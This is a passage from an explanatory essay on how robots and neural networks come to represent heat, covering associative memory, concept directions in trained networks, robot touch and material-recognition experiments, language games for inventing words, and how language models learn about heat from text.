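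When the robot touches a dry iron pan at 200 °C, warming is +1 and vapour is −1. Its warming link is 0 and its vapour link is 1, so it predicts −1, no damage, and burns its fingertip. The error is 2. At a rate of 0.25, the warming link rises to 0.5 and the vapour link falls to 0.5. The robot now predicts 0 for the pan, which is better, but its prediction for dry ice has also dropped from 1 to 0, so learning about the pan has partly erased what it learned from the ice. Practising the old touches along with the new one helps, but no pair of values for these two links can predict all four touches exactly.

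A hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the prediction and whose value no sensor sets, can solve this. Suppose one turns on only when there is neither warming nor vapour. The robot can then predict 1 when the unit is off and −1 when it is on, which is right for the stove, the ice, the metal and the pan. Nobody has to design the unit. In backpropagation, the usual training method, the computer works out how much each link contributed to the error, including links into hidden units, and adjusts all of them slightly. After many examples, hidden units come to respond to whatever improves the predictions.

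A robot could form a pattern for heat without being explicitly trained to. It needs much the same information to predict what its skin will feel, what its camera will detect and what people will say. A pattern over its hidden units that tracks heat reduces several prediction errors at once, so training will tend to produce one if the robot has experiences in which heat affects what it has to predict.

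A brain may use both kinds of memory. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* distinguishes between memories that a partial cue can retrieve and implicit memory, which error-driven learning stores in a network's connections. It suggests that CA3, a region of the hippocampus, may be a pattern-completing memory like a Hopfield network.

### Interference, limited capacity and accidents

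When a network stores several patterns in the same links, each pattern can disturb the recall of the others. Two patterns don't disturb each other if they agree on exactly half their units. The stove and the dry ice agree on three of their six channels, so neither disturbs the recall of the other. Random patterns usually agree on slightly more or less than half, and the small disturbances add up.

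Hopfield calculated how quickly this happens. In a network of 100 units with ten random memories, the memory being recalled pushes each unit in the right direction with a strength of 50, while the other nine add noise with a typical size of about 21. Each unit then has slightly less than a 1 percent chance of being wrong, so about 40 percent of memories should come back without errors. In his simulations, 60 percent did. With five memories, recall was almost always perfect. With 15, about half the memories came back with fewer than five errors, and the rest turned into something quite different.

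His limit was about 0.15 memories per unit, which is less than one random pattern for the six-channel robot. Past the limit, the network not only fails to store the latest memory but can no longer retrieve any of the earlier ones. One remedy is to keep every link between −3 and 3, so that new events gradually overwrite old ones and the network keeps only recent memories. The robot might then lose the memory of its only encounter with dry ice after a few weeks of ordinary cooking.

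The number of patterns an associative memory can hold, its capacity, depends heavily on its design. *Associating words to visually recognized objects* (Knoblauch, Fay and colleagues, 2004) describes a robot that responds to spoken commands using cell assemblies in which only a few units are active at a time. The capacity of such a memory grows with (n / log n)², where n is the number of units. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 units multiplies it by about 56, compared with ten in Hopfield's network. *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding* describes newer versions of his network whose capacity can grow exponentially. Attention, the operation a language model uses to draw on earlier words, is a special case of these newer networks.

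More capacity doesn't prevent false memories or accidental links. Hopfield stored five memories in a network of 30 units and ran it from random starting states. About 10 percent of the runs ended in stable patterns with no obvious meaning. A robot whose network has such a pattern might mistake a mixture of signals for a familiar kind of object.

Accidental links can form while the robot is idle. If it records 1,000 idle events with all six channels at −1, in addition to the four touches in the table, the links within the groups are 1,004 and the links between them are 1,000, so heat and harm are almost completely fused again. Subtracting each channel's average value before multiplying fixes most of this. The link between warming and damage is then about half as strong as the link between warming and glow, which seems right because one of the two hot touches did damage.

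Such corrections don't help when the robot's experiences are misleading. If the only person who says "hot" near the robot wears a red apron, red aprons will become part of its concept until someone without one says the word. The product rule also ignores order. It gives the same link whether damage makes the arm withdraw or withdrawing the arm causes the damage, for instance by knocking over a pan of boiling water. The robot could learn the difference by predicting what comes next, or better, by moving its arm on purpose and seeing what happens.

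### Whether a concept is more than its associations

In the example, the robot's concept of heat consists only of links between channels. Some people think the same is true of human concepts. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1990) writes in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* that what something means depends on how it connects to other things we know, and that "a thing with just one meaning has scarcely any meaning at all."

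A stronger thesis is that a concept such as "cold" consists entirely of its associations with other concepts, with the senses and with actions. On this view, the nerve endings for cold send the brain signals that, like any other input, carry no label. As the brain learns to predict these signals, it forms a cluster of units that tend to be active together. The cluster becomes linked to ice and shivering because cold, ice and shivering each make the others more likely. A full description of these links would fully explain what "cold" means. It also follows that nobody could write out the concept as code in any reasonable time, though people can write the learning rule and let a machine learn the associations from experience.

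The six-channel network shows that this thesis needs the channels' connections to the body as well as their links to each other. After the fourth touch, the links within the heat group and within the harm group are all 4, and the links between the groups are all 0. Swapping the two groups would leave these numbers unchanged, so nobody could tell from the links alone which three channels are about heat. They would have to find out which channel runs to the skin thermometer and which to the arm. Larger networks are far less symmetrical, and their internal links might be enough to identify what each part is about. Programs have matched the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary or translated text, because words relate to each other in similar ways in both.

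One objection is that people also associate "cold" with cold cases, cold personalities and the Cold War. If all these associations are part of the concept, no two people have the same concept of cold, and each person's concept changes whenever they form a new association. Defenders can reply that the core of the concept is predicting signals from the cold receptors, and that the other uses grew out of this core by analogy. This is plausible, but it treats some associations as more central than others, and a list of associations doesn't show which ones are central.

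A more serious difficulty is that a link has only a strength, which doesn't show how the two concepts are related. A strong link between "coffee" and "hot" could mean that coffee is hot, that it makes people hot or that people want it hot. Harnad similarly said that a detector's label isn't yet a statement. Minsky thought that networks of this kind were inherently bad at reasoning, that purely logical systems were bad at loose and uncertain connections, and that a mind needs both kinds of system. Large neural networks have since become good at a lot of reasoning, so the weakness probably isn't inherent in all networks, though it may be in those with only one kind of link and no way to combine patterns in steps.

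### Barsalou's perceptual symbols

In *Perceptual symbol systems*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1999) proposes that people think with the same brain systems they perceive with. When someone touches a stove, attention picks out one component of the experience, such as the heat, and brain areas that combine information from the senses store the pattern of activity for it. Later, these areas can partly reactivate the sensory and motor systems that were active at the time. As memories of the same component accumulate, they form what Barsalou calls a simulator, which can produce endless variations on it. On this account, having a concept of hot means being able to partly re-create what hot things are like. A person can use the simulator to classify a new object or to think about a stove in another room.

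Barsalou contrasts these perceptual symbols with amodal ones, whose internal structure has nothing in common with the perceptions that produced them. The threshold robot's label HOT is amodal. He also counts the hidden units of many neural networks as amodal, because their links start at random values and different starting values would give a completely different pattern for the same input. He exempts networks that use the same units for perceiving and thinking, as the six-channel robot does. When this robot senses warming, the association turns on the same glow channel that its camera uses, so its idea of a glow is a faint version of detecting one. The robot would then need to distinguish imagined glows from real ones, or it might try to cook on an unlit stove.

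His evidence comes partly from brain damage. Damage to the visual system makes it harder for people to think about categories that they know mainly by sight, such as birds, which is hard to explain if concepts are stored separately from perception. He also argues against mixed theories such as Harnad's, in which a name gets its meaning from stored perceptions. He asks why such theories need an amodal symbol at all if the perceptions alone connect the name to the world.

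Harnad could answer that names are easy to combine, and that "not hot" is simple to write but difficult to picture. Barsalou thinks simulators can handle such combinations too, and that even abstract concepts come from complex simulations that include a person's own mental states. A concept like the temperature at the centre of the Sun, about 15 million °C, would test this view for heat, because people can reason about it but have never felt anything like it. Brain imaging also complicates Barsalou's account, because a large network of regions responds to meaningful input whichever sense it comes through. The brain seems to have more abstract codes as well as sensory ones.

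### The case for single units

Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain spreads its concepts over many cells. *Representation in the Brain* (Roy, Perlovsky and colleagues, 2018) collects ten articles on the question. Four argue that a single cell or a small, dedicated group of cells represents each abstract concept, and three argue for patterns over a modest number of cells. Asim Roy's article relies on recordings from individual neurons. Some of these neurons respond to a whole category of things, some respond to several senses at once, and "Jennifer Aniston cells" respond to one person in whatever form that person appears.

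If each concept has its own cell, other parts of the brain can read it without decoding anything, and storing a new concept doesn't disturb the old ones. A few spare copies of the cell would answer the usual objection that losing the cell means losing the concept. Knoblauch and colleagues add that overlapping patterns can express similarity. If the patterns for "hot" and "warm" share half their units, whatever the robot learns about one partly carries over to the other. Two separate cells would need an extra link to do the same.

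The recordings are weaker evidence than they seem that a single cell represents a concept. Researchers can record from only a tiny fraction of a person's neurons and show a limited number of pictures. If just one neuron in the brain responded to Jennifer Aniston, they would almost certainly not have found it. So there must be many such cells, and each probably also responds to things that nobody tested.

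Jonathan Edwards, another contributor, thinks that both kinds of coding occur. A neuron receives a pattern from many other cells, so its input is distributed, but it gives a single response to that pattern. An engineer could give the six-channel robot a seventh unit that receives the three heat channels and turns on when most of them are on. This unit would be a local code for heat that depends entirely on the pattern across those three channels.

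### Reading a concept as a direction

The seventh unit works because someone knew which channels to connect it to. In a trained network, concepts are usually mixed together over the hidden units, and it might seem that nobody could get them out again. Often they can. Take two hidden units, A and B, where training has made A equal to heat plus harm and B equal to heat minus harm:

| Object | Heat | Harm | Unit A | Unit B | (A + B) / 2 |
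|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot stove | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Dry ice | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Cold, safe metal | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Warm radiator | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

Neither unit represents heat by itself. A is 0 for both the dry ice and the radiator, and B is 0 for both the stove and the cold metal. But half the sum of A and B is the value for heat, and half their difference is the value for harm. On a graph with A along one axis and B along the other, heat increases along one diagonal and harm along the other. A network can therefore represent a concept as a direction even when no single unit represents it.

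Researchers can find the heat direction without knowing how the units combine heat and harm. They take the network's average activity over hot objects and subtract its average over objects that aren't hot. The hot objects in the table average (1, 1) and the others average (−1, −1), so the difference is (2, 2), which points along the heat diagonal. The choice of examples matters as much as it did for the robot. Without the radiator, the difference is (3, 1), which is the heat direction with half as much of the harm direction mixed in. If researchers used it to measure heat, their readings would also depend on danger.

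The same arithmetic works on large language models, whose internal patterns cover thousands of units. A space with that many dimensions has far more directions at nearly right angles to each other than the network has units. The network can therefore represent more concepts than it has units, with little interference as long as only a few are active at once. To look for concepts they haven't chosen in advance, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each internal pattern by adding up a few directions from a long list. They then check which inputs activate each direction and name it.

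Some concepts take more than one direction to represent. In some language models, for example, the days of the week lie around a circle, which takes two. A name such as "heat" for a direction is also a person's guess, and it may be wrong for the same reason as the label UNDERSTAND in McDermott's example. A direction can separate hot things from cold ones in the researcher's examples even if the network never uses it. To test whether the network does use it, researchers can increase or decrease the activity along that direction and see whether the network's output about hot things changes.

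## Robots that formed concepts and learned words for them

The learning robot in the kitchen has an advantage because its builders know which wire comes from the skin thermometer and which goes to the arm. In 1997 David Pierce and Benjamin Kuipers worked with a simulated robot that received numbers from its sensors and could send numbers to its motors, but had no information about what any of them were for. *Bootstrap Learning of Foundational Representations* (Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, 2005) describes how the simulated robot worked out the layout of its own body.

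The robot first moved at random and recorded its sensor readings. It sorted the sensors into rough groups by the range of values each produced. Within each group, it calculated how closely the readings from each pair of sensors rose and fell together. Sensors that sit side by side usually detect nearly the same thing, so a strong correlation suggests that two sensors are neighbours.

Suppose a robot has four thermometers in a row across its palm, and someone has plugged them in at random as A, B, C and D. On average, as the hand moves around the kitchen, the readings of A and C differ by 1 degree, as do those of C and B, and of B and D. A and B differ by 2 degrees, as do C and D, and A and D differ by 3. Only the order A, C, B, D fits these numbers, though the robot can't tell which end is the left. Pierce and Kuipers's robot did something similar in more dimensions. It placed its sensors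 in a space where similar ones were close together, then flattened that space into a two-dimensional map.

With this map, the robot could detect patterns moving across its sensors and find the motor signals that produced the main kinds of movement. It then looked for features in its readings, such as sudden jumps and lowest points, that changed predictably when it acted. By the end it could follow a wall, correcting its distance as it went, although nobody had defined "wall" for it.

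Its designers supplied the learning methods, the order in which to use them and the kinds of feature to try. Kuipers and colleagues acknowledge that this was background knowledge, although abstract. They describe a later simulated robot that relied on more general methods. It learned large actions for itself and could use as few as nine of them to finish a task that took 300 small movements.

A robot can also produce its own training labels. In another of the group's experiments, a robot in a real office corridor grouped the places it visited by how they looked to its sensors, and often put different places in the same group. It worked out which place was which by exploring and building a map. Using the places' identities as labels, it learned the subtle differences between them and recognised them with 100% accuracy. A kitchen robot could use touch in the same way to find out which of two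 similar-looking pans is hot, then search the camera images for a difference it had missed.

### Learning "cool" by touch

None of those robots sensed heat or learned a word. *Using Robotic Exploratory Procedures to Learn the Meaning of Haptic Adjectives* (Chu, McMahon and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-armed robot whose fingertips had a heated core under a soft silicone skin. The fingertips measured pressure, vibration, temperature, heat flow and changes in their own shape. The robot touched 51 objects ten times each. Each time, it tapped the object, squeezed it, held it for ten seconds and slid its fingers down it at two speeds.

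Four volunteers felt the same objects without seeing them and chose adjectives for each from a list of 34. An adjective applied to an object if at least three of the four chose it. The list included "cool" but not "hot", and the researchers left out scalding objects, which could damage the fingertips. The objects were typically at room temperature, so "cool" couldn't mean having a low temperature. The objects differed in how quickly they drew heat out of a warm finger.

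The researchers programmed the movements and chose 47 measurements to take from each one. For each fingertip, two of these concerned heat: how much left the fingertip during contact, and how quickly its core changed temperature. The robot learned which measurements went with which adjective.

The robot didn't learn "cool" very well. The researchers scored each adjective by F1, which has a maximum of 1. For "cool", F1 combines the share of the robot's "cool" labels that were right with the share of the cool objects it found. The score was between 0.32 and 0.43, depending on the movement. A robot would score 0.43 if, for example, half the objects it called cool were cool and it found three in eight of the cool ones. "Hard" reached 0.91. The training set had 13 hard objects but only six cool ones, which probably explains part of the gap. Holding the object was the best way to detect coolness,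 as one would expect, but sliding was almost as good.

A second method followed the signals over time and combined several movements. On eight new objects, its average score over the whole vocabulary was 0.79, compared with 0.57 for the first method. These averages don't show how well either method performed on "cool".

In a larger study from the same line of work, 36 students each felt 20 of 60 objects and rated them on five-point scales, including one for "cold" and one for "warm". *Learning to Predict Perceptual Distributions of Haptic Adjectives* (Richardson and Kuchenbecker, 2020) used these ratings with the robot's recordings of 600 touches. A program searched the recordings for short patterns from which it could rebuild the signals, which replaced measurements chosen by hand. A neural network then learned to predict the ratings from those patterns. It predicted both the typical rating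 and how the ratings would be spread across the scale. For one plastic cutting board, its predictions of the "cold" ratings were off by less than half a point on average.

Richardson and Kuchenbecker also trained versions of the network with one kind of sensor missing, to find out which sensors each word depended on. "Warm" depended mainly on the temperature sensors, but "cold" depended more on pressure. They suggest this is because most of the objects that conduct heat well were also hard and smooth, and these properties may have been easier to detect than cold itself. So the robot could predict "cold" fairly well without relying mainly on heat, but it might have misjudged a soft object from the freezer.

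The students also tended to rate hard objects as colder. But people can separate hardness from coldness when they need to, and a robot that has only touched these 60 objects may not be able to. Richardson and Kuchenbecker noticed a related problem with "sticky". Almost nothing in the set was sticky, so the robot predicted the ratings very well but had learned only how non-sticky objects feel.

### Telling metal from cold wood

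A robot can identify materials from heat flow alone. In *Material Recognition from Heat Transfer given Varying Initial Conditions and Short-Duration Contact*, Bhattacharjee, Wade and Kemp (2015) trained a program to recognise 11 materials from the temperature curves of a heated sensor. It was right 84% of the time after half a second of contact and 98% after a second and a half. The researchers supplied the sensor and the names of the materials, and the program learned which curves belonged to which names.

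This can go wrong when an object isn't at room temperature. The contact-temperature formula has two unknowns, the object's effusivity and its temperature, but a single touch gives only one contact temperature. Using the earlier values for skin, wood and aluminium, aluminium at 20 °C gives a contact temperature of 20.6 °C, and so does wood at about −17 °C. If the formula's assumptions hold, the two feel the same for as long as the contact lasts.

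In *Material Recognition via Heat Transfer Given Ambiguous Initial Conditions*, Bhattacharjee, Clever and colleagues (2020) tested this on 32 people. Each person touched blocks of aluminium, wood and cold wood with one finger, in random order and without seeing or hearing them, and said "metal" or "wood" each time. The researchers had measured each person's finger temperature and set the cold wood's temperature accordingly. People identified the room-temperature wood every time and the metal 94% of the time, but they called the cold wood metal in 93.8% of trials, as if everything were at room temperature.

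The researchers then gave a robot the same task in three versions:

| What the robot had | Result |
|---|---|
| One heated sensor, trained on wood and metal at room temperature | Made much the same mistakes as people |
| The same sensor, with cold wood added to the training | Identified the ambiguous materials correctly 79% of the time |
| Two sensors that started at different temperatures | 100% correct |

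The extra training helped because real blocks don't follow the formula exactly, and the start of the temperature curve contains a little useful information. Nobody knows whether people could learn to use the same cue.

The third version removes the ambiguity itself. Suppose two fingertips made of the same material start at temperatures Ta and Tb and touch the same object. Subtracting one contact temperature from the other cancels out the object's temperature:

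difference = e1·(Ta − Tb) / (e1 + e2)

Here e1 is the effusivity of the fingertips and e2 that of the object. With one fingertip at 33 °C and the other at 20 °C, the difference is about 0.6 degrees for the aluminium and 9.8 degrees for the wood, whatever the object's temperature. A second fingertip would also let the threshold robot calculate effusivity without already knowing the object's temperature, which its earlier calculation from a heated fingertip required.

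These results complicate the contrast between built-in and learned concepts. More experience took the robot from near-total failure to 79%, but a better body, which an engineer had to devise, took it to 100%.

### Webs of concepts

The touch experiments treated each word separately, but *A Probabilistic Concept Web on a Humanoid Robot*, by Çelikkanat, Orhan and Kalkan, linked a robot's concepts so that activity in one could spread to others. The robot, an iCub about the size of a small child, collected data on 60 objects, 45 of them for training, using a depth camera, a microphone and the touch and position sensors in its fingers. People had labelled each object with one of six nouns, such as "cup" or "ball", and one adjective from each of five pairs, such as hard or soft. The robot could also perform 13 actions, including grasping, shaking and throwing.

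For each noun and adjective, the robot compared 92 measurements across all the training objects with that label. It treated a measurement as typical of the concept if it was consistently high or consistently low, and ignored it if it varied too much. It also recorded which concepts occurred together. When it met a new object, it looked for the combination of concepts with the lowest energy, as a Hopfield network does. Here the energy has two parts:

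energy = misfit with the sensors + misfit with past combinations

A strong memory of what goes together can therefore override a weak signal. In one test the robot had to push a ball without grasping it first. From vision alone, it leaned slightly towards the wrong labels, "soft" (55%) and "noisy" (54%). After activity had spread through the web, it settled on the correct ones, "hard" and "silent", with 100% confidence.

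Seven of the ten balls in the set were soft, so the web can't have made this correction from "ball" alone. It more likely relied on "round", since 37 of the 44 round objects were hard. If so, the robot might have given the same answer, with the same complete confidence, for a soft ball that looked the same. A kitchen robot with a web like this might classify a cold stove as hot because every stove it had touched before was hot.

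The researchers give detailed results for only six objects, one per noun, and the web got every noun and adjective right for all six. The robot also chose sensible objects to act on. When someone told it to throw something, with a box, a cup and two plates on the table, it chose the box. But the researchers had decided beforehand that the robot should never throw cups or plates and had left those actions out of its training, so the rule it learned from its own history was one they had put there.

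XCR-1, a small three-wheeled robot built by the Finnish engineer Pentti Haikonen, runs on circuits made of groups of artificial neurons that link signals occurring together. It has no microprocessor or program. Separate groups handle vision, sound, touch, a shock signal that stands for pain, and a signal for pleasure. The groups are connected, so a signal in one can bring up an associated signal in another, as in the six-channel network. The robot has two wheel motors and a gripper, and it uses spoken words to report what it perceives.

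Haikonen argues that such a robot perceives in a way that a programmed one doesn't. But the lack of a program makes little difference to what the robot learns, because an ordinary computer could simulate the same circuits and form the same associations. XCR-1 also has a lot built in, since Haikonen chose its senses, wired them together and decided which signal would count as pain. The robot shows that associative circuits can link several senses to words and actions, but it has no heat sensor, and its vocabulary is too small to test how far the method goes.

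### How robots agree on a word

In the experiments with adjectives and nouns, people supplied the words. Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, wanted robots to invent their own. His method was the language game, a short exchange between two robots that look at the same scene and try to draw each other's attention to something in it. One common version works like this:

1. One robot, the speaker, picks an object as its topic.
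2. It looks for a category that fits the topic and nothing else in the scene. If it doesn't have one, it makes one.
3. It says the word it most strongly associates with that category, or invents a word.
4. The other robot, the hearer, looks up what the word means to it and points to the object that fits.
5. The speaker signals whether this is right, and points to the topic if it isn't.
6. Both robots adjust the strength of their links between words and categories.

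Suppose two robots play this game with a kettle, a mug and a pan whose temperatures, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The speaker chooses the kettle. The speaker has only two temperature categories, the upper and lower halves of the scale, and both the kettle and the mug are in the upper half. So it splits the upper half in two, leaving the kettle alone in the top quarter. It has no word for this new category, so it makes up "bolima". The hearer doesn't know the word, so the speaker points to the kettle. The hearer then finds a category of its own that singles out the kettle and links "bolima" to it.

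Another pair of robots might have invented "tuvo" for the same thing. If a robot has learned both words, each with a strength of 0.5, one successful game with "bolima" might raise that word to 0.6 and lower "tuvo" to 0.4. The robot will prefer "bolima" the next time it speaks, which gives other robots more chances to learn it. Small differences grow in this way until nearly all the robots use the same word, without anyone choosing it.

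Steels's best-known test was the Talking Heads experiment, which began in 1999. Its robots were pairs of movable cameras in several cities, pointed at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. Software agents travelled between them over the internet and took turns using the cameras. In the first few months, the agents played about 400,000 games and produced roughly 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but they mostly used a core of about 100 concepts.

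In a later study of colour, Steels and Tony Belpaeme compared simulated agents that played language games with agents that only learned to tell colours apart. Without the games, each agent developed categories that worked well enough for it but differed from those of other agents. The categories became more alike among agents that played the games. Sharing words therefore changed the agents' concepts as well as their labels, and it could also change where agents draw the boundary between "warm" and "hot".

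In a 2008 chapter, Steels declared the symbol grounding problem solved. He argued that robots could now make their own categories from their sensors, invent words for them and agree on those words, with no person supplying the meanings. People still designed the sensors, the rules of the game and the goal of succeeding at it. Steels could fairly reply that evolution gave people comparable things.

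### Combining words

In *Towards Grounding Compositional Concept Structures in Self-organizing Neural Encodings*, Butz and Zöllner accept that research has largely solved the problem of agreeing on names, but they think the deeper problem of how concepts come to combine remains. A robot that knows "hot", "touch" and "pan" still has to work out the difference between "touch the pan that isn't hot" and "don't touch the hot pan". This fits Harnad's view that names attached to detectors are only an inert taxonomy until the system can combine the names.

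Butz and Zöllner describe a simulated robot, with two wheels and a camera, that made some progress on this. A hand-written program drove it through examples of two kinds of action: moving to an object of a certain colour, and turning to one of five angles relative to such an object. A neural network then learned to produce the same movements. The researchers told the network which recordings showed the same action, but not that an action consisted of a verb, an object and an angle.

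The network could later perform combinations missing from its training. For example, if it had only moved towards objects of a certain colour, it could still turn to a certain angle from one. The researchers found that the small set of units that selected the action represented the parts of each combination separately. One direction in their activity corresponded to the angle, another to the verb, and two more arranged the colours in a ring. This is the same kind of structure as the separate directions for heat and harm, and it explains why the network could combine parts it had never seen together.

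It worked only when the units that selected the goal were separate from those that turned vision into movement, and when the first group multiplied the effects of the second instead of adding to them. Other designs failed to generalise in this way. Someone also had to sort the recordings into types of action, and the network learned no words. An earlier robot by Yuuya Sugita and Jun Tani did connect words to actions, but with only three verbs and six colours.

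So Steels's claim is reasonably well supported for names, but much less so for symbols in Harnad's full sense. The robots that came closest to combining concepts in 2008 had tiny vocabularies.

### Pointing at a stove

A language game can succeed even when the two robots mean different things by the same word. If the speaker points at a lit stove and says "hot", the hearer might take the word to mean hot, metal or dangerous, because the stove is all three. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1960) made this problem famous in *Word and Object*. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, food, or an attached part of a rabbit.

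More examples rule out many of the wrong guesses:

| What the robot meets | Hot | Metal | Dangerous | What people say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit stove | Yes | Yes | Yes | "hot" |
| Kitchen knife | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing about heat |
| Mug of tea, cool enough to hold | Yes | No | No | "hot" |

The mug is enough to rule out both "metal" and "dangerous". The knife is weaker evidence, because people don't mention everything they notice. Researchers call this cross-situational learning, and experiments suggest that infants do it too. But it requires the right variety of examples, which the 60 objects in the touch experiment didn't provide for "cold".

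Quine argued that more examples wouldn't settle what "gavagai" means. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts, so pointing can't separate the two meanings. In the same way, a robot can't find out by touch whether "hot" describes the pan or only the pan's surface, because it never touches one without the other. Quine considered asking the speaker questions such as "is this the same gavagai as that?", but the linguist has to translate those questions too, and can translate them in more than one way.

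People learn words despite this ambiguity, perhaps because they share biases about what words are likely to mean. Children, for example, tend to assume that a new noun refers to a whole object. Robots in a language game share the biases their designers gave them, such as the same sensors and the same way of splitting a scale in two, and this accounts for some of their success. Many of the remaining ambiguities may not matter for a household robot. It will avoid the same pans whether it takes "hot" to describe the pan or its surface. But a robot that confused "hot" with "metal" would make noticeable mistakes, such as treating a wooden spoon in boiling soup as if it weren't hot.

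### Learning by trial and learning by hearsay

Harnad distinguishes two ways to acquire a category. In "sensorimotor toil", the learner tries things out and corrects its mistakes. In "symbolic theft", it gets the category from a description in words it already knows. A robot that has learned "coal" and "hot" by toil can acquire "ember" from a single sentence, without having to touch one.

Angelo Cangelosi and Harnad compared learning categories by trial with learning them from others' calls, in a simulation of creatures that fed on mushrooms. The creatures had to learn by trial which mushrooms to eat and which to mark. A third category depended on a combination of the features that defined the first two. Some creatures had to learn it by trial too, while others could learn it from the calls made for the simpler categories. When the two groups competed, those that learned from calls always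 took over the population. Cangelosi and Harnad suggest that this advantage may be why language evolved.

It is a toy world, and the designers chose a third category that the calls could describe. Still, the saving is plausible for heat, where each trial can cause a burn. But theft can't replace toil entirely, because a description only helps a learner who already understands the words in it. For the same reason, nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

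Theft carries another risk, which the mushroom world leaves out because all its creatures had the same body. A robot may have learned "too hot" from damage to a hand very different from a person's, so when a person tells it that something is "too hot to touch", the two may be applying the phrase to different temperatures.

### A gripper that can touch 85 °C

Suppose only objects above 85 °C damage a robot's gripper. The robot learns by trial, so it comes to apply "too hot to touch" to everything above that temperature. For people, the limit is different and depends on the object's material. If touch starts to hurt at a contact temperature of about 45 °C, the contact formula gives a limit of roughly 46 °C for a thick aluminium pan and 81 °C for a wooden spoon.

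| Object | Contact temperature for skin | Damages the gripper | Too hot for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium pan at 40 °C | 40 °C | No | No |
| Wooden spoon at 60 °C | 40 °C | No | No |
| Aluminium pan at 60 °C | 59 °C | No | Yes |
| Wooden spoon at 90 °C | 47 °C | Yes | Yes |
| Aluminium pan at 90 °C | 87 °C | Yes | Yes |

The robot and the person agree about four of the five objects. Someone who tested the robot only on those four would conclude that it knew what "too hot to touch" means. The robot would then hand them the pan at 60 °C, which can burn skin within seconds.

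Touching more things won't correct this, because the robot is already right about its own gripper. It needs evidence from people, such as hearing someone say "ow, too hot" about a pan that it can hold without harm. The evidence has to cover temperatures that affect the two bodies differently. If people only comment on freshly boiled kettles and cold plates, the robot's concept won't change.

As with the threshold robot, lowering the threshold won't be enough, because this robot also has to account for how readily an object gives up its heat. It could measure this with two fingertips at different temperatures, then learn from people's comments how this property combines with temperature.

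The robot can also overcorrect. If it replaces its own concept of "too hot to touch" with the human one, it won't pick up a pan at 60 °C, which is a job someone might want it to do. It needs to learn that "too hot to touch" depends on who is touching. People allow for this difference with each other, as when a cook who can hold a hot plate warns a child not to touch it.

### Robots with language models

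More recent robots mostly get their words from language models, which learn from a huge amount of text, including text about heat, before they control any hardware. Engineers then train the models further on recordings from a robot. Designers no longer need a language game to give the robot a vocabulary, but they do need to connect the words it already has to its sensors.

Touch was one of the first senses after vision that researchers linked to language in robots. In *Beyond Sight*, Jones, Mees and colleagues (2025) further trained robot control models that had learned mainly from camera images, adding touch and sound and using language to link the senses. The robots could then follow instructions that combined how an object looked with how it felt. Like many current touch sensors, those in the robots' fingertips used small cameras to film a soft gel as it changed shape. Such sensors detect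 shape and texture very well, but they can't distinguish a hot pan from a cold one because both press the gel in the same way.

Some newer robot fingertips can detect heat, but models that use them don't necessarily learn from it. Digit 360, a fingertip from Meta, has many sensors, including one for heat. In *Tactile Beyond Pixels*, Higuera, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used these fingertips to learn a general representation of touch from about a million contacts, training it on images, sound, motion and pressure, but not on heat.

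In *OmniVLA* (2025), Guo, Wang and colleagues added an infrared camera, a radar and a set of microphones to a robot controlled by a vision and language model. They turned the infrared readings into coloured regions laid over the ordinary camera image, so that the model could use what it had already learned about pictures. The robot succeeded in 84% of its trials on tasks that needed the extra senses, far more than a version with only an ordinary camera and clearly more than one that received the raw sensor data.

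The heat signal in this robot is partly a labelled number and partly a learned pattern. A person chose how to convert infrared readings into colours, much as the threshold robot's programmer chose how to convert volts into degrees. The model then learned from examples how to respond to the coloured regions. The raw data worked less well, which suggests that hand-made labels still help when a robot has few examples to learn from, though the result might be different with much more training data.

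The hand-made part also introduces errors of its own. An infrared camera estimates temperature from the radiation an object gives off, and polished metal gives off very little, so an aluminium pan at 80 °C can appear close to room temperature. A robot that only has the overlay will treat the pan as cool, whatever its language model has learned about pans. A robot that also touches things with a heat-sensitive finger could discover the error and learn not to rely on the overlay for shiny surfaces.

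## What language models learn about heat from text

Unlike the threshold robot, which senses heat but learns nothing about it, a language model that works only with text learns for itself which words go with "hot". It learns from far more text than a person could read, but it has no body and no heat sensor. The learning robot formed its concept of heat while sensing heat, so comparing it with a language model helps to show how much can be learned without sensing.

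Language models learn about heat from text such as recipes that give oven temperatures, first-aid pages that describe scalds, novels in which people snatch their hands away from stoves, and physics textbooks that cover heat flow between touching bodies. A good language model can therefore explain why an aluminium pan at 58 °C burns skin faster than a wooden spoon at 80 °C, a comparison the threshold robot gets backwards. But it can't find out which pan in a real kitchen is hot unless someone tells it or connects it to a sensor.

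### How predicting words places "hot" near "burn"

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's errors in predicting the next token. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that this training gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts.

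Simple counting can produce the same effect. Suppose someone counts how often six words appear near "finger", "kitchen", "beach" and "payment" in a small collection of text:

| Word | "finger" | "kitchen" | "beach" | "payment" | Similarity to "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| burn | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| stove | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| summer | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.61 |
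| cold | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.99 |
| tax | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.11 |

Each row of four counts is a crude embedding. The last column is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Calculating it means multiplying the two lists number by number, adding the results and dividing by the lengths of both lists. For "hot" and "summer" this gives 22 / (5.83 × 6.16) = 0.61. "Hot" is close to both "stove" and "summer", although the similarity between those two is only 0.15.

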